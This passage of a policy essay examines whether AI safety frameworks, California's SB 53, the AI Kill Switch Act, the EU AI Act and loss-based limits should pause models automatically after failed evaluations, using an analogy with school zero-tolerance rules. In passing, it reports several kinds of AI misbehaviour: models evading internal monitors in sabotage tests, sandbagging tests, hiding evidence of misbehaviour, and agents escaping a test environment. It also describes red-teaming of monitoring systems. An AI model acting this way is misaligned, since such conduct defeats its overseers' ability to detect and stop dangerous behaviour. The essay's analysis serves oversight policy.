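| No prosecutorial discretion | Met: each risk report must address whether models have crossed a threshold | Met: the Safety Advisory Group must assess results that suggest a crossing | Met: reaching an alert threshold leads to an assessment |
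| Strict construction | Absent: the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Absent: leaders weigh the evidence as a whole | Absent: staff judge how close a model is to the critical level |
| Strict liability | Absent: the duty to delay depends on competitors | Partly met: a competitor's release is an excuse, but only under set conditions | Partly met: release needs an adequate safety case, but some security measures depend on other developers |
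| Mandatory punishment | Partly met: outside review can become compulsory, but a pause is rarely required | Partly met: safeguards are compulsory, but leaders may accept the remaining risk | Partly met: a response plan is compulsory, but its contents are open |
| Harsh penalty | Absent: the usual minimum is a report or a review | Partly met: missing safeguards block release and, at the Critical level, development | Partly met: an inadequate safety case blocks general release |

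## What laws, bills and official proposals say will happen

A developer can usually change its own safety framework without outside approval, so governments have begun to add rules. Most of these rules and proposals would let officials stop a model, but few would stop one automatically. None of the American laws and bills described here requires an automatic stop when a model fails an evaluation. The closest European equivalent to such a requirement is a commitment that developers can choose whether to sign.

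### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), is a disclosure law. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework but sets no particular standards for it, according to an analysis for a State Assembly committee (California State Assembly, 2025). Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply with a framework under which a failed evaluation leads only to more tests.

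A large developer must, however, follow the framework it publishes, including any consequences it has written for itself. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without the safeguards its framework requires, it might therefore be breaking state law as well as a promise.

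The companies can also replace their frameworks with weaker ones. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. SB 53 would punish a company for breaking a strict promise but let it replace that promise with a vague one, which gives a cautious legal department some reason to prefer vague promises.

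SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. It doesn't give the state power to stop the model in response to a report. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count as an incident, but not if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

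Ziosi and colleagues see California's law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, much as Anthropic saw transparency laws in general. On this view, the law gives the state no power to stop models because California was not yet ready to say when to use it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to another California State Assembly analysis. It would also have required a way to shut models down, outside audits and a new state board. The prohibition would still have been a standard in Kaplow's sense, because someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

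### A shutdown power for California

By November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom wanted the state to be able to order the immediate shutdown of an AI model in an emergency. His announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presented this and other recommendations that a state agency had developed with four outside experts. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and companies would need verified plans for containing a dangerous model.

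Most of these recommendations need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, but Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

The shutdown power may be narrow. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The developer would therefore have the first chance to act, and state officials would step in if it did not. This would let the people who know the system best handle the first hours of an emergency, but officials might spend those hours finding out whether the company was refusing to act or was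 just slow.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, argues that "emergency" calls for a judgment and gives officials nothing to measure. Officials would have to decide under pressure with whatever evidence was available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, however, praised the recommendations for their detailed guidance on shutdown powers. Guidance can help officials decide well, but it wouldn't oblige them to act unless the legislature turned it into a duty.

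The announcement sets no fixed consequence for failing one of the independent tests. The baseline standards would be the natural place to set one, since companies would have to follow them. A standard could, for example, bar developers from releasing a model until it passes a particular safeguard test. If the standards only require developers to run the test, the company will decide what to do after a failure unless the emergency power is used.

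California might also limit recursive self-improvement. The announcement describes this as a power to cap the practice, while Bullock calls it a ban. Unlike a ban, which would bind every developer as soon as it took effect, a power to set a cap would do nothing until an official used it.

### The order against Fable 5

The federal government has already used an export control order, issued in June, to stop a model without a law written for that purpose (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The order cited national security authorities but came with little documentation, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026).

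Neither Anthropic's account nor the news coverage mentions a written trigger that the reported jailbreak had met. Anthropic said competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same weakness. If so, a written rule applied evenly would have stopped both GPT-5.5 and Fable or neither. The government did not have to explain why it treated the two models differently, because it was using a general power over exports.

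### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would replace this sort of improvisation with a legal power designed for AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, and it is still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

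The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
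- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or other structured testing. A failed evaluation therefore can't trigger the bill's emergency power. Astra evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in some sabotage tests, but under this bill the government could issue orders only if the model did the same thing in ordinary use.

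The exclusion gives companies less reason to avoid tests whose results could halt their work. But it also requires the government to wait until the behaviour appears outside the laboratory, even after clear warning from a test. Congress could protect the incentive to test in other ways, such as allowing only a short hold after a bad test result and reserving shutdowns for real incidents.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that the bill's exclusion for red-teaming is hard to apply. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out of that environment. Even then, the bill might not apply to OpenAI, because it covers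 only systems that a company offers to others.

It also covers only systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new model for its first months, however capable it was. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, so the model had earned nothing in 2025. The exemption would not apply if "technology" means the whole Claude family, and the bill requires the Homeland Security Secretary to update the definitions every year.

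The Secretary decides whether an event counts as a covered incident, but must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If it does count, the Secretary "may" order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending a single account to shutting the system down. The company must preserve the model's weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, which the department must then verify.

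A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. These defaults favour caution because a stopped model stays stopped unless someone decides otherwise. By contrast, under the pre-release testing framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer can release its model if the government's testers miss their deadline.

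Under the bill, the company can appeal against an order, and Congress receives a report about each one. Neither safeguard applies when the Secretary doesn't issue an order, and the Secretary doesn't have to record the reasons for not issuing one. The bill therefore does little to guard against officials who are too timid or too friendly with a particular company.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is far more than the roughly $1.4 million a day it would take in from a system earning $500 million a year. A company earning $20 billion a year from a system would take in about $55 million a day and might be able to afford defiance for a while, although the Attorney General could also take it to court. There is no minimum fine, and the Secretary must consider how culpable the company was and whether it tried in good faith to comply.

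Other members of Congress have rival plans. Bureau of AI describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act, released on November 19, that would let the government stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". The FRONTIER Act focuses on oversight, audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations of these kinds on developers, which could have blocked part of California's plan. In a November summary, its sponsors instead propose keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but they have not yet published revised text.

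### Europe's powers and its code

The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives officials broader powers, which they can use without waiting for a developer to cause an accident. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to be in this category. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026.

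The European Commission may test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may require the developer to reduce that risk. It may also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. Before requiring these measures, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding instead. A developer that intentionally or negligently disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

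A bad evaluation can therefore lead to a model's withdrawal in Europe, which makes the Act more relevant to failed tests than the American bill. But the Act uses the word "may" at each step, so the Commission can decide not to test a model, or can find a serious risk and accept a promise instead of a withdrawal.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to an automatic rule. Developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to deciding in advance which systemic risks they will accept, using measurable tiers of risk and a safety margin much like Karnofsky's buffer. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce the risks and, where necessary, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

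The code's duty to stop begins with the developer's own assessment. The developer chooses the tiers, interprets the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the code has the same weakness as OpenAI's promise to minimise risks "sufficiently". Under the code, however, European officials can examine the assessment and act if they disagree with it.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Amodei says the accord advocated placing evaluators inside companies, as Anthropic has done. In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside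 auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These deadlines are for hiring people and writing standards, and do not require anyone to stop a model. The auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards. The accord could still make later rules easier to apply, because a government that wants to act on failed evaluations needs someone to confirm that a model has failed.

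### Amodei's speed limit

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". As he lists them, none includes a fixed consequence for failing a test.

The speed limit, his waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, is the most automatic part of the plan. Suppose a developer uses each new model to build the next one, and each takes four months. If the developer had to wait two or three months before using a new model this way, and could do nothing useful in the meantime, each round would take six or seven months. In practice the developer would keep working with its older models, so the delay would be shorter.

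Every significantly more capable model would have to wait, even if it had passed all its safety tests. No official would have to find that the model was dangerous or that the company had done anything wrong, but someone would have to define "significantly more capable". If a law defined it by a score on an ability evaluation, a model that scored above the threshold would have failed in the sense used here. The fixed-length wait would then be an automatic consequence of a failed evaluation, although Amodei does not present it as one. The threshold would also give developers a reason to keep their scores just below it.

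### Who must act and who may

Most of these texts require companies to publish, test and report, but let officials decide whether to order a model to stop. A sudden shutdown could harm people who depend on the system, which is one reason for caution. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability.

But a power is useful only if someone will use it, and the Fable order suggests that officials may use one unpredictably. The code of practice and the speed limit show that a measure can require a stop without an official deciding first, although neither is a binding law that requires a stop after a failed test.

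The table scores each measure on Wein's six features, treating whatever event triggers the measure as the violation. For the speed limit, that event is the arrival of a significantly more capable model, which is not a violation in the ordinary sense. The Fable order is left out because it enforced no published rule about failed evaluations. Wein's sixth feature concerns the minimum penalty, so a measure that allows a shutdown but never requires one lacks this feature.

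| Wein's feature | SB 53 | California recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act | EU Act and code | White House accord | Amodei's speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement | Partly met: developers report some incidents | Met: independent tests at every stage | Partly met: incidents in tests do not count | Partly met: developers must test models with systemic risk | Open | Implied: covers every significantly more capable model |
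| No prosecutorial discretion | Absent: the Attorney General chooses cases | Open | Absent: the Secretary need not rule on an incident | Partly met: signatories must judge each risk, but the Commission chooses cases | Absent: voluntary | Open |
| Strict construction | Absent: developers write their own frameworks | Open: depends on how a law defines an emergency | Absent: the Secretary interprets the trigger | Absent: signatories set their own criteria | Absent: voluntary | Open: depends on the meaning of "significantly" |
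| Strict liability | Partly met: good faith excuses some false statements | Open | Partly met: orders need no fault, but fines take it into account | Partly met: the code's stop needs no fault, but fines do | Absent: voluntary | Implied: good test results are no exemption |
| Mandatory punishment | Absent: no minimum fine | Absent: the state may order a shutdown | Absent: the Secretary may issue an order | Partly met: signatories must stop, but the Commission need not act | Absent: voluntary | Met: a fixed wait |
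| Harsh penalty | Absent: no required stop | Absent: no required shutdown | Absent: no required minimum | Partly met: signatories may not proceed until they find the risk acceptable | Absent: voluntary | Partly met: 60 to 90 days, for one use only |

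## Must every model be tested and every failure pursued?

A pause rule applies only to failures that somebody finds. Two of Wein's features, full enforcement and no prosecutorial discretion, concern this early stage. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already call for a decision once a result looks bad, but they are much less strict about which models the developer must test, how often and how thoroughly.

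Wein forbids enforcers to use discretion over violations they have observed. That is nearly enough in a school, where a teacher can hardly avoid seeing a fight. But nobody can see a dangerous ability in an AI model until someone tests for it, and a developer that only has to act on what it has observed can avoid acting by not testing. Full enforcement for AI therefore has to include a duty to test.

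### Which models, and how often

A developer's most capable model is often one that the public has never used. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) presents Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the published charts include three internal models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic has not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released, on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. A rule that required tests only before release would not yet have applied to any of the three.

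METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, so testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved an unreleased model. How often a developer tests also matters. Anthropic's three internal models appeared within about four months, so a developer that tested twice a year could build three such models between rounds of tests.

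Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, creates another gap in testing. It can add abilities or remove a model's refusals, so a pass for the original model is weak evidence about its fine-tuned versions. This is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. Their developers would need to test a version they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model after its release, but nobody can withdraw it then.

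Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each developer adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only when it can understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. A loss limit would be hard to overlook, because developers already measure loss during training and don't have to decide separately to test for it. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A loss limit could therefore miss a dangerous ability that a model acquired at that stage. It would work better as a trigger for further tests than as a replacement for them.

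### How hard the testers try

A dangerous model can pass a test because the testers gave it too few attempts. Suppose a model writes a working attack on some target in 2% of its attempts. If the testers let it try once, there is a 98% chance that they will see no working attack. If they let it make 100 independent attempts, as a patient attacker would, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

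A threshold therefore means little unless the rule also sets how much effort goes into the test. The rule would have to specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, how long it has, and whether the testers first remove its refusals.

Even a developer that tries hard may run out of useful tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release it but wrote that the company's process for reaching that decision "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers about Opus 5.

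Models may also spoil a test by deliberately underperforming, as Astra could. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants developers to protect the tools that record what models do as carefully as other critical security systems.

### Why enforcers look away

Wein warns that zero tolerance can defeat its own purpose. Suppose a school expels any child who brings in something that could serve as a weapon, and a playground supervisor finds that a child has done so by accident. A supervisor who thinks expulsion is far too severe may pretend not to notice. Another may enforce the rule only against children they are prejudiced against. The strict rule might then deter less than a milder one would.

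An AI developer has a stronger motive to overlook a failure than the supervisor does, because it bears the penalty itself. It is more like a student whom the school trusts to search his own bag. If a failed evaluation would stop its next product, the company can test late, when customers are waiting and its own staff already rely on the model, or test weakly, by giving the model few attempts or poor tools. It can also avoid recording the result. For example, an engineer might try the test informally, see the model do alarmingly well and tell a manager, who puts off the official run.

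A team can do this without lying, because it can sincerely believe that its tests are not ready. The incentives make this behaviour likely, but they are not evidence that any particular company has done it.

Punishing people who come forward encourages people to look away. *Are Zero Tolerance Policies Effective in the Schools?* (American Psychological Association Zero Tolerance Task Force, 2008) describes a ten-year-old girl who found a small knife in her lunchbox, where her mother had put it for cutting an apple. She immediately handed it to her teacher, and the school expelled her for possessing a weapon. Other children could reasonably conclude that they should keep quiet about such discoveries.

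A developer might reach the same conclusion if reporting a failure led to a pause and hiding one led to nothing worse. Excusing honest developers from the pause would not help, because their models would be just as dangerous. Hiding a failure therefore has to have worse consequences for the developer than reporting it.

### What happened in schools

American schools adopted strict rules on a large scale in the 1990s, and their experience offers some evidence about whether such rules make enforcement more consistent. The task force found surprisingly few data that directly tested the assumptions behind zero tolerance, and those data tended to contradict the assumptions. It found no evidence that mandatory penalties had made discipline more consistent. Suspension and expulsion rates varied widely between schools, and the variation seemed to depend as much on the schools and their staff as on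 the students.

Some of the studies behind that last finding date from 1979 and 1982, before zero tolerance spread to schools. They show how uneven discipline can be, but not how a strict rule affects that unevenness. The review is better evidence that supporters of zero tolerance had not proved their case than that strict rules make enforcement worse.

Wolf (2010), in *Moving Away from Zero?*, reports that the number of fights in one school district in Tacoma, Washington, fell from 194 to three between 1991 and 1994, a drop that supporters of zero tolerance credit to the policy. Students may have stopped fighting, but if Wein is right, teachers who disliked the penalty may also have stopped reporting fights. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A regulator would have the same problem if developers reported fewer failed evaluations after a strict pause rule took effect.

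Explicit zero-tolerance rules were also rarer than their reputation suggests. *The Law, Policy, and Portrayal of Zero Tolerance School Discipline* (Curran, 2017) examined the state laws in force in 2013 and the handbooks, codes of conduct and policy manuals of 219 school districts, 80% of the eligible districts in a random sample. Only seven states and 12% of districts used the words "zero tolerance", but 98% of states and 67% of districts required expulsion for at least one offence.

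The documents of about a third of districts therefore omitted a penalty that nearly every state's law required. Those districts may still have followed state law, but a principal who relied on the handbook would not have found the rule. The figures are less representative of small districts and charter schools, because Curran more often failed to obtain their documents.

A case study of one suburban high school shows how discretion can return under a zero-tolerance policy. For *Zero Tolerance* (Vanderbilt University, 2008), Janell Wood interviewed school administrators, district staff and a school resource officer. The administrators had no formal training in enforcing the policy, and the assistant principals, who were critical to interpreting it, were the least trained of all. Because the policy's terms were unclear, officials had room to interpret them, and they sometimes did not discipline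 students as the policy required.

One school can't show how common this was. Still, an AI evaluator who must decide alone whether a strange result counts as a failure is in much the same position as those assistant principals. Wood also found that other students often reported the violations. Outsiders can report AI models' failures too, as the Amazon researchers reportedly did when they found the Fable jailbreak.

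### The exception in the Gun-Free Schools Act

The Gun-Free Schools Act of 1994, the best-known American zero-tolerance law, made federal education money depend on a one-year expulsion for any student who had a gun at school. But the Act, as Curran quotes it, requires states to let the head of a school district modify the expulsion "on a case-by-case basis" if the change is in writing. By Wein's standard, then, the Act lacks mandatory punishment.

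Curran found a similar exception in every state law that required expulsion. Wolf reports that most state and local policies limited officials' discretion. Both may be true, since a policy can narrow an exception without removing it. Wolf also cites a finding that local officials waived zero-tolerance policies 30 to 40% of the time, which suggests they used the discretion they had.

It makes sense for the exception to come after a teacher reports a gun, because teachers have less reason to hide one if a more senior official can still reduce the penalty. That official must put the decision in writing, so outsiders can count the exceptions and ask about them, which they can't do when teachers ignore guns. A waiver rate of 30 to 40% may be far too high for dangerous AI models, but a regulator could at least notice it and tighten the rule.

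### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside reviewers of AI companies mostly saw what the companies chose to give them. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. A reviewer who depends on a company for evidence can assess the tests the company ran, but has little chance of discovering that it avoided one.

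Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, have a better chance of noticing when a developer puts off a test or leaves a bad result unrecorded. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff.

By mid-October, six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on risk. METR does this work unpaid and accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

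Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require cuts, as it did in METR's assessment of AI research at the company. An outsider may therefore learn of a bad result without the public learning the details.

Accenture, a consulting company, is in a more awkward position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, and Accenture has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a shared pool or a government, but neither exists yet. A pool would allow someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator.

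Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, who would report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of Anthropic's AI research done by AI. Several organisations would be harder to influence than one, but the evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. OpenAI had published no comparable plan by mid-October.

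Short visits by one or two outsiders can still be productive. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several. Both visits tested monitoring rather than dangerous abilities.

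Access of this kind also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator with an employee's access would be a much more valuable target.

### Duties to report, whistleblowers and random retests

A duty to report would require a developer to tell a regulator about every failed evaluation within a set time. California's SB 53 imposes a more limited duty. Besides incident reports, it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer that makes no assessment therefore has nothing to summarise.

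A stronger duty would require developers to register each test before running it, as medical researchers register clinical trials. If a developer then abandoned a test or withheld the result, the regulator would see a registered test with no result. The developer could still run informal tests before registering one, so registration would work best with an embedded evaluator who could ask what staff had already tried.

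Whistleblowers can reveal what is missing from a register. Several people will usually know when a company has avoided a test, and any of them could report it if doing so were safe. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection against retaliation covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a sales manager who learns of a postponed test may not be protected.

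Random retests depend less on anyone's courage. Suppose that an outside body gives each model a one-in-five chance of a retest every quarter, and that a retest always reveals a hidden failure. The chance of discovering a hidden failure within a year is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If a retest reveals the failure only half the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

The penalty needed to deter a developer from hiding a failure also depends on these figures. In the earlier example, a developer was 5 better off releasing a failed model than waiting. To remove that advantage, the penalty would have to exceed 5 ÷ 0.59, or about 8.5, if the retests were perfect, and about 14.5 if they missed half the failures. Halving the share of failures that retests catch weakens deterrence as much as halving the number of retests. An outside body that can't draw out a model's abilities as well as the developer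 can would need to retest more often or impose heavier penalties.

### Where the rule should be strictest

One good objection to pursuing every possible failure is that false alarms add up. If a safe model takes 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A rule that treated every alarm as a proven failure would stop most safe models tested this way. The rule should therefore require someone to decide each case, starting with a simple check such as a retest, and should allow them to decide that the model did not fail.

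The other objection is that people may report failures for bad reasons. Wein worries about children who report one another to settle playground quarrels, and a company could similarly make exaggerated claims about a rival's model. An independent body should be able to reject an implausible claim quickly, as long as it records why. This is compatible with Wein's second feature because that feature covers only plausible cases.

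With those allowances, a pause rule should most fully meet the features of full enforcement and no prosecutorial discretion. Others can examine and perhaps reverse an official's decision to waive a pause, but they have nothing to examine if the developer never runs the test. No developer can test every model for every conceivable ability, so the strict duty should cover a published list of models and tests, with a minimum effort for each. The list should include internal models.

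Wein's warning also means that some of the six features can work against others. A heavier consequence gives a developer more reason not to find a failure, so a rule written with all six features may still lack full enforcement. A regulator that wants long pauses will therefore need more outside testing than one that wants only a two-day hold.

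## Can the trigger be read only one way, and should any excuse count?

A developer that has run every required test can still avoid a pause by reading the trigger narrowly or by offering an excuse. Strict construction, in Wein's sense, rules out the narrow reading, and strict liability rules out the excuse. Both features are hard to adopt because a trigger can have more than one meaning and a test can give a wrong result. A number seems less open to interpretation than a sentence, so the limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed in November 2026 are a good test case.

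### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the token that really came first, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the real second token, and so on, then its loss over a test text of *n* tokens is

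*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Perplexity, the other common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. For the second model, perplexity is 2, the same as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens.

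Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, learning to predict. He published the losses of OpenAI's own models, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability these models assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

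Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when losses reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what those abilities will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. This is the best reason to want a limit on loss, because ability evaluations cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. A loss limit could stop a developer before it builds a model with unforeseen dangers.

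The proposal is an if-then commitment triggered by a loss figure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of what developers might have to achieve before passing the first limit: a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Later limits would follow in the same way. Pachocki named no figure for the first limit, and OpenAI staff said soon afterwards that the company was not making a specific proposal.

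Developers may not have long to choose a trigger. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed test text from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

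### What a loss limit would miss

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's figures and replied with Anthropic's own. His main objection was that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the supporting numbers. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses score 130, 133 and 140.

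GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss than the other OpenAI models, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. A low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how much it has gained since pretraining.

OpenAI's published curve supports this objection. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A regulator watching only loss would have seen hardly any progress while models learned to reason at length and work as agents.

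A loss limit might at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity. Their benchmark scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). This assumes that the leading companies' models behave the same way, and Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially once a loss limit leaves companies with no other way to improve their models.

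Kaplan's other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thinks a company could change its training to worsen the loss figure without making the model worse, at almost no cost. He also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to cause unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks models practise on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore make models less safe even if developers complied with it.

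Besides loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would verify the figures for models that nobody else can access. He thinks these measures would work well with Amodei's waiting period for new models.

Kaplan's measures would catch much more of the danger than loss does, but they fit strict construction worse because they leave more room for interpretation. The score on an ability index depends on which benchmarks its makers include. Whether a model can evade monitoring depends on the monitors and on how hard the testers try to get it to do so. The speed of research is open to interpretation too, since Anthropic applied a single definition quite differently in its two November statements about its own threshold.

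### A number still needs a judge

Even a plain loss figure can be disputed. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and using more tokens per word lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their models' losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70. A rule that pauses models with a loss per token below 0.80 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would be much closer to a simple limit.

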